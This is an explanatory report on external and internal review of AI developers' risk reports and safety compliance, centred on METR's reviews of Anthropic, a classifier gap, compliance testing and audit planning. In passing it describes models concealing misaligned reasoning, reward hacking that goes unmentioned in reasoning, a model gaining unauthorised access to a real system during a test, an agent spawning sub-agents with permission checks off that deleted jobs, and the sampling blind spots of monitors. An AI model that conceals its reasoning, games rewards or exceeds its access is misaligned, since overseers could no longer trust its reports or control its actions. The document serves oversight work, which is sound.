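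| Evaluation awareness may distort the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed | Significant | Tests of how well it can tell an evaluation from real use, including after training to do so |
| Anthropic didn't explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data | Significant | A list of the steps involved and the precautions already in place |

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed 12 in total. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have disappeared. METR says the published report dealt with many of the original objections. The totals don't show which ones, or whether the drafters found better evidence or just made a sentence more cautious. A log with the old and new wording next to each objection would show this and help the next report's reviewers.

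The grades are only as precise as the conclusion they refer to. Anthropic said it didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. If "very low" could mean one in 10,000 or one in 100, an objection that multiplied the estimated risk by ten might still count as leaving the conclusion unchanged. A reviewer can avoid this problem by asking the drafters, before the review starts, how high the risk would have to be for the company to act differently.

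### METR's main objection

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could have fooled its tests only by recognising them and planning a deception without writing any of this reasoning down, which it thought very unlikely. METR replied that hiding a motive might take very little reasoning, because training could have taught the model not to mention misaligned goals, particularly if it had sometimes been penalised for mentioning them. Recognising a test might be equally automatic. METR therefore thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious.

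Cheating during training is one way this could have happened. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and sometimes the model gets the reward without doing the work. Anthropic trained against the cheating it caught, which may have taught Opus 4 to cheat less, or to cheat in ways that were harder to catch. The company pointed out that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the cheating detected in its code. It expected the mentions to fall faster if the model was learning to conceal its cheating. METR didn't find it obvious what rate to expect and thought Anthropic had overstated this evidence.

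METR was also unimpressed by Anthropic's use of experiments with planted faults, including the one in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. The planted behaviour was broad, common and surprising, so METR found the auditors' success unremarkable, especially when they had the training data. It wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch something much rarer or more sophisticated.

An objection to one claim can weaken the overall case more than its grade suggests. Suppose a catastrophe requires the model to be capable enough, to have dangerous goals that the alignment tests missed, and to get past the monitors. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met and the three are independent, the combined chance is one in 1,000. But a model that instinctively hides its motives might get past the alignment tests and the monitors for the same reason. If those two failures always occurred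 together, the chance would be one in 100.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had given no cause for alarm. METR thought the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes the consensus of 1,000 attempts. Even that ability would probably be far below what serious sabotage requires. METR's agreement therefore relied heavily on Claim 1, which becomes harder to defend with each more capable model. METR advised Anthropic to develop ways of showing the limits of models that can already do tasks that take people tens or hundreds of hours.

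### What the internal team contributed

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the stress-testing team. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the report's team says the reviewers had access to all the information the drafters had. They checked the facts, analyzed many of the results themselves and wrote a critique. They disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

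The stress-testing team wrote a separate report on the evidence that Opus 4 was below the autonomy threshold, and Anthropic passed it to METR. The team had seen the full text, so it could also comment on the redactions. According to Bowman and colleagues, the drafters largely agreed with both reviews but didn't endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but decided to publish without waiting for consensus.

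The two reviews differed mainly in what each team was well placed to check. Ziegler and Hubinger could reanalyse results and knew the company's methods from the inside, whereas METR had to ask for each piece of evidence and sometimes take the answer on trust. Yet METR's request for details led Anthropic to correct its account of the training pressure. The internal team could have pursued the same question more easily, but access is of little use to reviewers who share the drafters' assumption that something is negligible.

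METR received a draft of the internal review soon after it started its own. This probably saved time and helped METR ask better questions, but it also makes the agreement between the two teams weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Each team could instead write down its objections and risk estimate before seeing the other's, then exchange drafts.

### METR's reviews in 2026

The pilot was practice, but Anthropic prepared its report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with its policy. It planned to publish the report shortly after the model's launch in February 2026. METR (2026) received the unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

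METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and the tests had missed some low-severity misaligned behaviour, which suggested that similar behaviour might remain undetected. METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model in February, so METR's agreement in March is weaker support for that decision than it first appears.

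A lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence of safety if no one has looked thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a test that was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic did not discover this until August. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts for such cases had missed a set that it found only while collecting material to share with METR. The incident happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but the pilot review had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

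METR gave its harshest verdict in May 2026, on the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although METR accepted the claim on other evidence. The weaknesses METR found in the staff survey would have been fairly easy to fix. METR also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

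METR published two reviews of each of these reports, one of the version it first received and one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. This is a better record than the pilot's totals. METR advised readers to rely on the earlier review, which is sensible because a later rewrite can't improve a decision that executives have already made. In the updated version of its May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

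For the August 2026 report, Anthropic rebuilt its argument about misalignment around eight claims. It separated known misalignment from misalignment it might have missed, and misalignment that is always present from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It also explicitly claimed that its threat modelling was sufficient. This structure is easier to test, but there is more to check. For instance, Anthropic called severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four arguments, each of which supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But two of the four were experience with earlier models and the latest alignment tests, and a shared blind spot in how Anthropic tests its models could weaken both.

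In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but they are unlikely to notice when a premise is false. For example, they can't tell from a general description of a safeguard that staff had left it off for some users, as happened in the classifier gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the company's check.

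METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models.

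It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's own reviewers had raised the same points. The company published the stress-testing team's review of the pilot and gave METR a draft of the team's review of the Opus 4.6 report, so the team was still doing this work in early 2026. But outsiders can't tell from this whether the team had already complained about evaluation awareness, or how the drafters replied. The main text of the misalignment chapter in the August report has no section under the team's name. If Anthropic published a redacted internal review with every risk report, readers could see whether METR was finding new problems or repeating ones the company already knew about.

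### Claude's review of the August report

The misalignment chapter has a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", between Anthropic's overall assessment and its plans for the future. The chapter is about the danger that Claude models might secretly pursue harmful goals, so Anthropic was asking a model to judge the case for trusting models like it.

An AI reviewer is practical because it can work at a scale people can't. It can read the whole report, every cited document and thousands of transcripts in an afternoon, and do so again after each revision. After Anthropic found the January incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

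The same episode shows how such a review can fail. The July search had also relied on an AI agent and missed all the relevant transcripts. A thorough review can look convincing even when it covers the wrong documents. Models trained in similar ways may also overlook the same weaknesses, and a model that wanted to protect itself or its successors would have a reason to call the argument sound.

A company can reduce this problem by treating Claude's criticism and its approval differently. If Claude points out that two figures in the report are inconsistent, a person can check them, so Claude's motives don't matter. If Claude approves the report, nobody can check the approval without doing the review again. The company should therefore answer Claude's objections but give its approval little weight until it knows how often Claude misses problems.

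The stress-testing team could measure this by inserting 20 errors of different kinds into an old risk report and counting how many the model finds. Some should be simple, such as a wrong number, and others should be flaws in the argument, such as a missing route to harm. The team could also plant some errors that make Claude look safer than it is and others that make it look more dangerous. If the model catches the second kind much more often, the company has a reason to distrust the model's reviews. Another developer's model would be a useful comparison, although sending it an unredacted report would create a security problem.

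### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some would help attackers or competitors. It wanted evaluators to see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

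According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team had six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Their access to internal tools was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. But Anthropic can still require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

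Continuing access lets a reviewer investigate directly and raise concerns earlier. METR learned about the training pressure on Opus 4 by asking a question and waiting while Anthropic investigated. Someone who works in the building could look for the relevant records themselves or hear about a problem from colleagues. They could also follow a model during training and raise doubts before the company has a finished report to defend. But people who share an office tend to become friendly and see problems in the same way. Banks' second-line teams had this difficulty with senior management, and outside reviewers can have it too.

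The most serious dispute about redactions so far came three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

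That is a reasonable motive, since a report on how AI accelerates research could easily help someone else do it. But it means outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR did what it could by including a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them.

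Redactions mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, because evidence about research speed tends to be more commercially valuable than evidence about monitoring. If so, outside reviews will tend to be least transparent about the capability that Anthropic's policy treats as a trigger for external review.

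### The argument over METR's independence

A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges thought this comparison badly misleading because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while METR's staff would be there by invitation.

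Gyges's most serious complaint is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

The complaint also concerns money. METR doesn't accept cash from AI developers for its work, but it does accept free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Its recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely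 to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

Karnofsky was also one of the four people who wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed. This doesn't show that METR went easy on the report, and the review is full of detailed criticism. But a reviewer should disclose this sort of connection next to the verdict, where readers will see it.

The funding argument is probably the weakest of Gyges's points. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If the $10 million was part of that, it was about 14% of the total, so losing it would hurt METR but not close it. It matters more how many of the other donors also have a stake in Anthropic. The embedded team also uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, although Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

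Concerns about staffing and authority are harder to dismiss. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can review one important argument well, as METR's work on the pilot suggests, but they can't watch a whole company. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time. METR's staff presumably know this, which might make them more cautious about what they write, even if nobody threatens them.

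METR's record is consistent with either a captured reviewer or an honest one. In its reviews of the pilot, the Opus 4.6 report and the two sections on automated research, it agreed each time that the risk was low while criticising the argument. A captured reviewer might do this, criticising enough to look independent but never reaching a verdict that harms the company. An honest reviewer might do the same if the risk really was low. The May review counts somewhat against capture, because METR wrote that Anthropic hadn't made its case, which a friendly reviewer could easily have avoided. Better evidence will come when METR thinks a risk is too high and the company disagrees.

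In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anyone or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its position has since changed, now that Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues instead that outside teams should spend less effort checking a company's written case and more producing their own evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, recommends this because she thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. She also thinks the teams should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and can tell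 a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

This is partly an objection to reviewing risk reports at all, since a reviewer who works through a company's list of claims may never ask about something missing from it. METR's work suggests that checking a company's claims and investigating more broadly are both useful. Its line-by-line review of the pilot uncovered a false assumption about training, and its broader investigation of research speed addressed a question that METR thought the August report had answered too optimistically. Publishing evidence would also answer some of Gyges's complaint, because readers who can examine the evidence don't need to know about the evaluator's personal ties. But the November redactions show that Anthropic can withhold evidence just when it is most important.

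Anthropic could strengthen its evaluators' position without waiting for a law. It could sign a fixed-term contract with them, require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to end it early, and let someone outside the company settle disputes about redactions. It could also have a second organisation with different funders review the same report. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

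## Checking that the safety policy was carried out

A risk report alone doesn't show whether the safeguards it describes were running. A compliance test checks this by comparing the company's description with what its staff and systems did. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on the conversations of about 50,000 people hired through outside vendors. A compliance test should catch this kind of failure.

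### How to run a compliance test

The tester starts by turning each promise into a criterion that two people would apply the same way. "We use classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons" is too loose, because it would be true even if the classifiers covered only half of a company's traffic. The table suggests criteria for four of Anthropic's promises. The wording is illustrative and does not come from the company.

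| Promise | A criterion for testing it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers block dangerous biological requests | Every route to a covered model has blocked and logged such requests on every day since release | Test requests, daily logs, history of settings |
| Trusted users can get controlled exemptions | Every exempt account has a named approver, a reason and an end date | Account settings compared with approvals |
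| A risk report comes out every three to six months | No two consecutive reports are more than six months apart | Publication dates |
| At least 200 employees can read the unredacted report | At least 200 people had access when the report came out | Access records |

Some promises are hard to test. Anthropic, for example, promises "comprehensive internal feedback" on its risk reports, but counting the comments doesn't show whether the feedback was comprehensive. Before testing such a promise, the tester should ask management what would count as a failure. If nobody can answer, the tester should tell the board that the promise has no clear meaning.

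The tester then lists everything the criterion applies to. For a classifier, this includes the public app, the interface for software developers, cloud partners, staff tools and any platform that contractors use. The team that runs the classifiers may have forgotten some of these, so the tester needs a list from another source, such as the records of the servers that run the model. If the servers handled a billion exchanges in a month and the classifiers examined 990 million, somebody has to account for the other ten million. Even people looking for a problem can work from an incomplete list, as Anthropic did when its July search for security incidents left out some of the relevant transcripts.

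The tester then checks whether the safeguard exists and whether it ran throughout the period. A test request sent today shows only that the classifier works today. For earlier months, the tester needs the logs and the history of changes to the settings, since someone may have turned on the classifier only the week before the audit. If the logs for March are missing, the tester should record March as a failure, because otherwise staff could pass the audit by keeping no logs.

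Every exception should go on a list, including those that staff have already explained away, with its start, its end, how much traffic it affected and who knew about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example involving training environments, the tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Automated monitors had flagged some environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A second person checking a sample of the dismissed flags might have noticed the mistake.

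Finding the cause usually means asking "why" more than once. If a setting was wrong, for example, the next questions are why one person could change it and why nobody saw the effect. After the repair, someone other than the person who made it should repeat the original test, and repeat it again some weeks later in case another change has undone the fix. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. It reinstated these only after staff had fixed them, and each had to pass a new review before another training run could use it.

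### Anthropic's classifier gap

Anthropic first released models with the blocking classifiers in May 2025. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

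Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

Anthropic had already considered this kind of risk in October 2024, when it published non-binding plans for its future safeguards. The plans allowed for relaxing safeguards for some partners after assessing how trustworthy each partner was and how beneficial its work would be. This vetting would serve as a "compensating control" for the weaker safeguards. A compliance tester could have turned this plan into a criterion and asked for the vetting file of everyone whose traffic bypassed the classifiers. Anthropic had no such vetting of its own to show for the feedback platforms.

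The cause was a flag, a software setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Each effect is understandable, since researchers sometimes need to see a model's output without a classifier blocking it, and they may not want their experiments to fill the logs with false alarms. But because one flag did both, it also removed the records that would have revealed the failure. If the flag had left the logging on, reviewers would have started receiving alerts from the feedback platforms within days.

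The 2024 plans described four layers of defence: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a search for jailbreaks afterwards. Each layer was meant to catch misuse that the previous one missed. They protect a company only if they fail independently. On the feedback platforms, one setting turned off real-time blocking and also kept flagged traffic from reaching any reviewer.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open. It has since said the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The drafters had left the platforms off their list of places where misuse could happen, so a reviewer could have checked every claim in the report against the evidence and still missed the problem.

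The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered the gap. Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026, but it was about another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to the models, and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content. Investigating that incident could easily have led staff to the flag, though nobody has established that it did. How Anthropic found the gap matters to an auditor, because a company that finds a gap through its own routine checks has better controls than one that finds it by luck.

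### What the search of old transcripts found

After the discovery, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from neither.

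Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This was a thorough search by most standards, and there were probably no open requests for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence about someone who was trying to avoid notice. Anthropic itself thought an attacker might disguise misuse as red-teaming, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. A few people could have read the other 348 in perhaps a week, although they might not have been able to tell a malicious red-teamer's questions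 from an honest one's.

The shortness of the conversations also offers limited reassurance. The 50,000 people averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so one person could have spread a project over many short conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside security commentary on the document of that name, reports that Anthropic wants to keep customer data from its most capable models for 30 days because some harmful projects consist of requests that look innocent one at a time. For the same reason, Anthropic could group the old transcripts by person and search them again. It could also add invented harmful conversations to the search to see how many Sonnet 5 misses.

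Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons to "low" from "very low", even though it had found no misuse. It wrote that the gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An auditor would likewise have less trust in the company's belief that its other safeguards are on until somebody had tested them, because one safeguard was off for eleven months without anyone noticing.

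### Which line should have caught it

The first line had the earliest and easiest opportunity to catch the problem. When engineers launched the classifiers in May 2025, they could have sent one forbidden request through every platform and seen which ones answered it. The staff who ran the feedback platforms could have asked what the flag did before relying on it. Each group may have assumed the other had checked, which is a common failure when two teams share a safeguard and neither is responsible for where it applies. A named person should have been responsible for coverage across the company.

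The lack of alerts could have given the first line another clue. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags over eleven months average three or four a day. The blocking classifiers would not have flagged exactly the same transcripts, and red-teaming comes in bursts, so a day or even a week without alerts would prove little. But a month without alerts on a platform with 400,000 exchanges a day should have prompted a question, especially when some users' job was to ask for dangerous things.

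The second line's best chance to catch the problem came with the February risk report. A stress-tester could have asked the drafters for a list of all the traffic on which the classifiers did not run, and for proof that the list was complete. Red-teaming was unlikely to help, because people who try to get past a classifier normally do so where it is running. In February and March, while the flag was still on, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models, and found several new vulnerabilities. That work was useful, but it tested a different safeguard.

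Internal audit is well suited to finding a gap like this, which nobody is responsible for and which can be found without knowing any biology. An auditor who compared the server records with the classifier records would have seen that millions of exchanges were missing from one of them. An annual audit might have come a few weeks after the launch or almost a year later, so it works best as a backstop. The yearly third-party assessment in Anthropic's current policy might not have caught the gap, because it covers the company's main procedural commitments, and the company could have published every report on time while the flag was on.

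The first line should have found the gap in the first week. The later checks matter because first lines do miss things, but adding reviewers while leaving nobody responsible for coverage would be the wrong response to this case.

### How many checks it takes

A tester can't examine hundreds of millions of exchanges by hand, so they usually check a random sample. Suppose the classifiers skipped 1% of exchanges. The chance that *n* random checks all miss the problem is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. If 299 checks find no failures, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That may still be a lot of exchanges, since 1% of 133 million is 1.3 million.

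Random checks work much worse when all the failures are in one small stream of traffic. Anthropic's total traffic isn't public, so suppose the uncovered platforms carried 0.1% of it. The chance that 299 checks include at least one of their exchanges is 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 26%, so the tester would report no failures roughly three times out of four.

| Share of traffic without the safeguard | Chance that 299 random checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
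|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Even these figures hold only if the tester samples from all the company's traffic. The flag had stopped the logging on the uncovered platforms, so a sample from the classifiers' own logs would have missed them, however large it was.

Sending one test message through every route to the models works far better. A company with 40 routes needs 40 messages, and the first round will reveal any route the classifiers don't cover. Each message should be harmless but of a kind the classifiers must block, and the tester should confirm that they blocked it and that the log recorded the block. Repeating this every day would take 14,600 messages a year, fewer than the feedback platforms handled in an hour. Daily tests would have caught a flag like Anthropic's within a day.

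Sending one test message through each stream finds safeguards that are completely off, but it often misses scattered failures. If a classifier fails at random on 1% of requests in every stream, 40 messages have only a 33% chance of hitting a failure, so the tester still needs a larger random sample to find failures of this kind. The test also can't cover a route that is missing from the tester's list, so it is worth building the list from server records.

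Companies also sample in their everyday monitoring, and the same arithmetic applies. Anthropic's two monitors of internal use examine all of some kinds of traffic, 5% or 25% of others, and 0.2% or 0.02% of the rest. If a monitor independently picks 0.2% of exchanges, a model would have to misbehave in about 1,500 exchanges before the monitor had a 95% chance of examining at least one of them. That may be enough to catch repeated misbehavior, but the monitor would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage.

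### Technical and material breaches

Testers will find many cases where the company broke its own rules, and a board that receives 200 of these breaches with equal emphasis will probably miss the two that matter. A breach is material if it could reasonably have changed the level of risk or a decision about that risk, and technical if it could not.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy listed four shortfalls. One of them, a set of evaluations that finished three days late, is a good example of a technical breach because the extra time went into better elicitation. The same delay would have been material if the company had released the model before the evaluations finished.

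In another case, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. Under one reading of the policy, Anthropic had to amend it first. Anthropic believed that the new tasks measured autonomy better. If so, the breach was technical, but a tester should ask for both sets of scores for the same model, because a developer can also easily get a more reassuring score by replacing a test.

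The missing elicitation techniques are harder to dismiss, because without them the model may have scored too low, which could have led to the wrong decision. Anthropic's internal report on the model's capabilities had disclosed the limitation, so the decision-makers could take it into account. Only repeating the tests with those techniques could show whether the result would have changed.

The last shortfall concerned a safety buffer. Anthropic's evaluations were supposed to leave a margin for a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model would not reach a dangerous threshold before the next tests. In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish this margin. Anthropic did not know how to predict it with confidence, so the company relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but acknowledged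 that it might need quantitative predictions later. The breach could become material if capabilities started to improve abruptly.

Anthropic decided that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is plausible for the models of 2024, but the company was judging itself. It also dealt with three of the four at least partly by rewriting the policy to lengthen the deadline, clear up the ambiguity and note the problem with the buffer. Changing a bad rule is sensible, but a tester should still report the breach against the old wording, so that the board knows the company missed the target before management changed it. Anthropic also concluded that it needed to track its compliance better, and the classifier gap opened seven months later.

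That gap shows why materiality should not depend on whether anyone got hurt. It was material on any reasonable definition, because it left tens of thousands of people with unfiltered access to the models and changed a published risk rating. That is true even though Anthropic found no clear misuse and one could argue about which sentence of its policy was violated. A breach can also matter legally when it barely affects safety, because California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework.

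### Google's misapplied penalty

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide its thoughts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google measured the effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, signs of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that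 the penalty caused the drop.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had actually increased. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

The run was small and was not part of any production model, so for Google's customers this was a technical breach at most. The same breach in a production model would have been material, because the company might have relied on the reasoning as evidence that the model was safe. A tester should record a near miss like this and check whether the same code runs anywhere else. The mistake was also useful to Google, because few companies would deliberately train a model this way to find out how much harm it does.

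Anthropic has had the same problem in production training. In an August 2026 post, it said that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the models' reasoning, and traced this to several misconfigurations in its training software. It has since added technical measures to make this less likely. A developer that promises not to train on its models' reasoning should check what its training code does during each run, since its researchers may not know about a misconfiguration.

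Missing records can make it impossible to tell whether a breach was material. The August risk report describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company wasn't logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. A tester should treat such a breach as material until someone shows otherwise, because if unrecorded breaches counted as technical, the companies with the worst records would appear to have the fewest serious problems.

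## Planning and staffing an internal audit programme

A new internal audit function can't test everything a developer does for compliance, so it has to choose what to audit first, who will do the work, how much secret information they may see and how often to repeat the audits. Gomez and colleagues rate the options for each choice. They worked from auditing standards and research on AI governance rather than from audits of AI developers, so their ratings are informed judgements, and some look doubtful a year later.

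### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues sort possible audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model does, for example whether classifiers still block its dangerous answers under attack. System-level audits cover the safeguards and processes around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits check who makes decisions, what information they use, and whether they follow the safety policy. The researchers rate model-level audits as the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases, and governance-level audits as the least expensive and disruptive.

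The cost ranking is plausible, because governance audits consist mostly of interviews and reading. The researchers' claim that governance changes slowly is less convincing. Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July, so an auditor who mapped its rules in January would have had to redo much of the work.

Governance audits can also miss technical failures. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written risk registers and incident policies, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

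An audit that combines all three levels costs the most, but Gomez and colleagues expect its findings to last because controls at one level can make up for a failure at another. This works only if the levels don't fail together. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, a single software flag turned off both blocking and logging.

In its first year, a small team should probably concentrate on system-level audits. These audits can catch gaps like Anthropic's, and ordinary IT and security auditors already have most of the skills needed to do them.

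### Who does the auditing

In-house auditors get to know the company well and keep confidential information inside it, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly with established methods, but it needs access to sensitive material and may want to sell consultancy to the same client. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which a chief audit executive on the staff plans the work and hires outside specialists for parts of it. A company can also switch arrangements later. The British online bank Monzo outsourced its whole audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

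Co-sourcing suits AI developers. The researchers' main example is METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, which they cite to show that specialists can rely on a company's answers without seeing all the sensitive evidence. The example is awkward because METR was not working for an internal audit function, and because one of those answers became doubtful when METR asked for details. A chief audit executive should check such answers against the records before passing them on, and let the specialists check some of their own choosing.

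The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) apply to both in-house and outsourced auditors. The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, who reports directly to the board. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the audit function is independent. If the chief audit executive and senior managers disagree about an audit's scope or findings, the board must hear the facts. The team as a whole must have or obtain the skills its work requires.

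The standards also presume that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Suppose a new team at an AI developer has a chief audit executive, two experienced auditors, a security specialist and two machine-learning researchers. If both researchers have just left the developer's evaluation team, neither can audit the company's evaluations in the first year, so at least one should come from elsewhere.

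The IIA also lets companies lend staff to internal audit temporarily. This brings in expertise quickly, but a researcher who expects to return to the evaluation team has a reason to audit that team leniently.

### Giving auditors access to secrets

Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors need into four kinds, using categories from earlier research on compliance reviews.

| Information | Examples | What auditors can't judge without it |
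|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is accountable |
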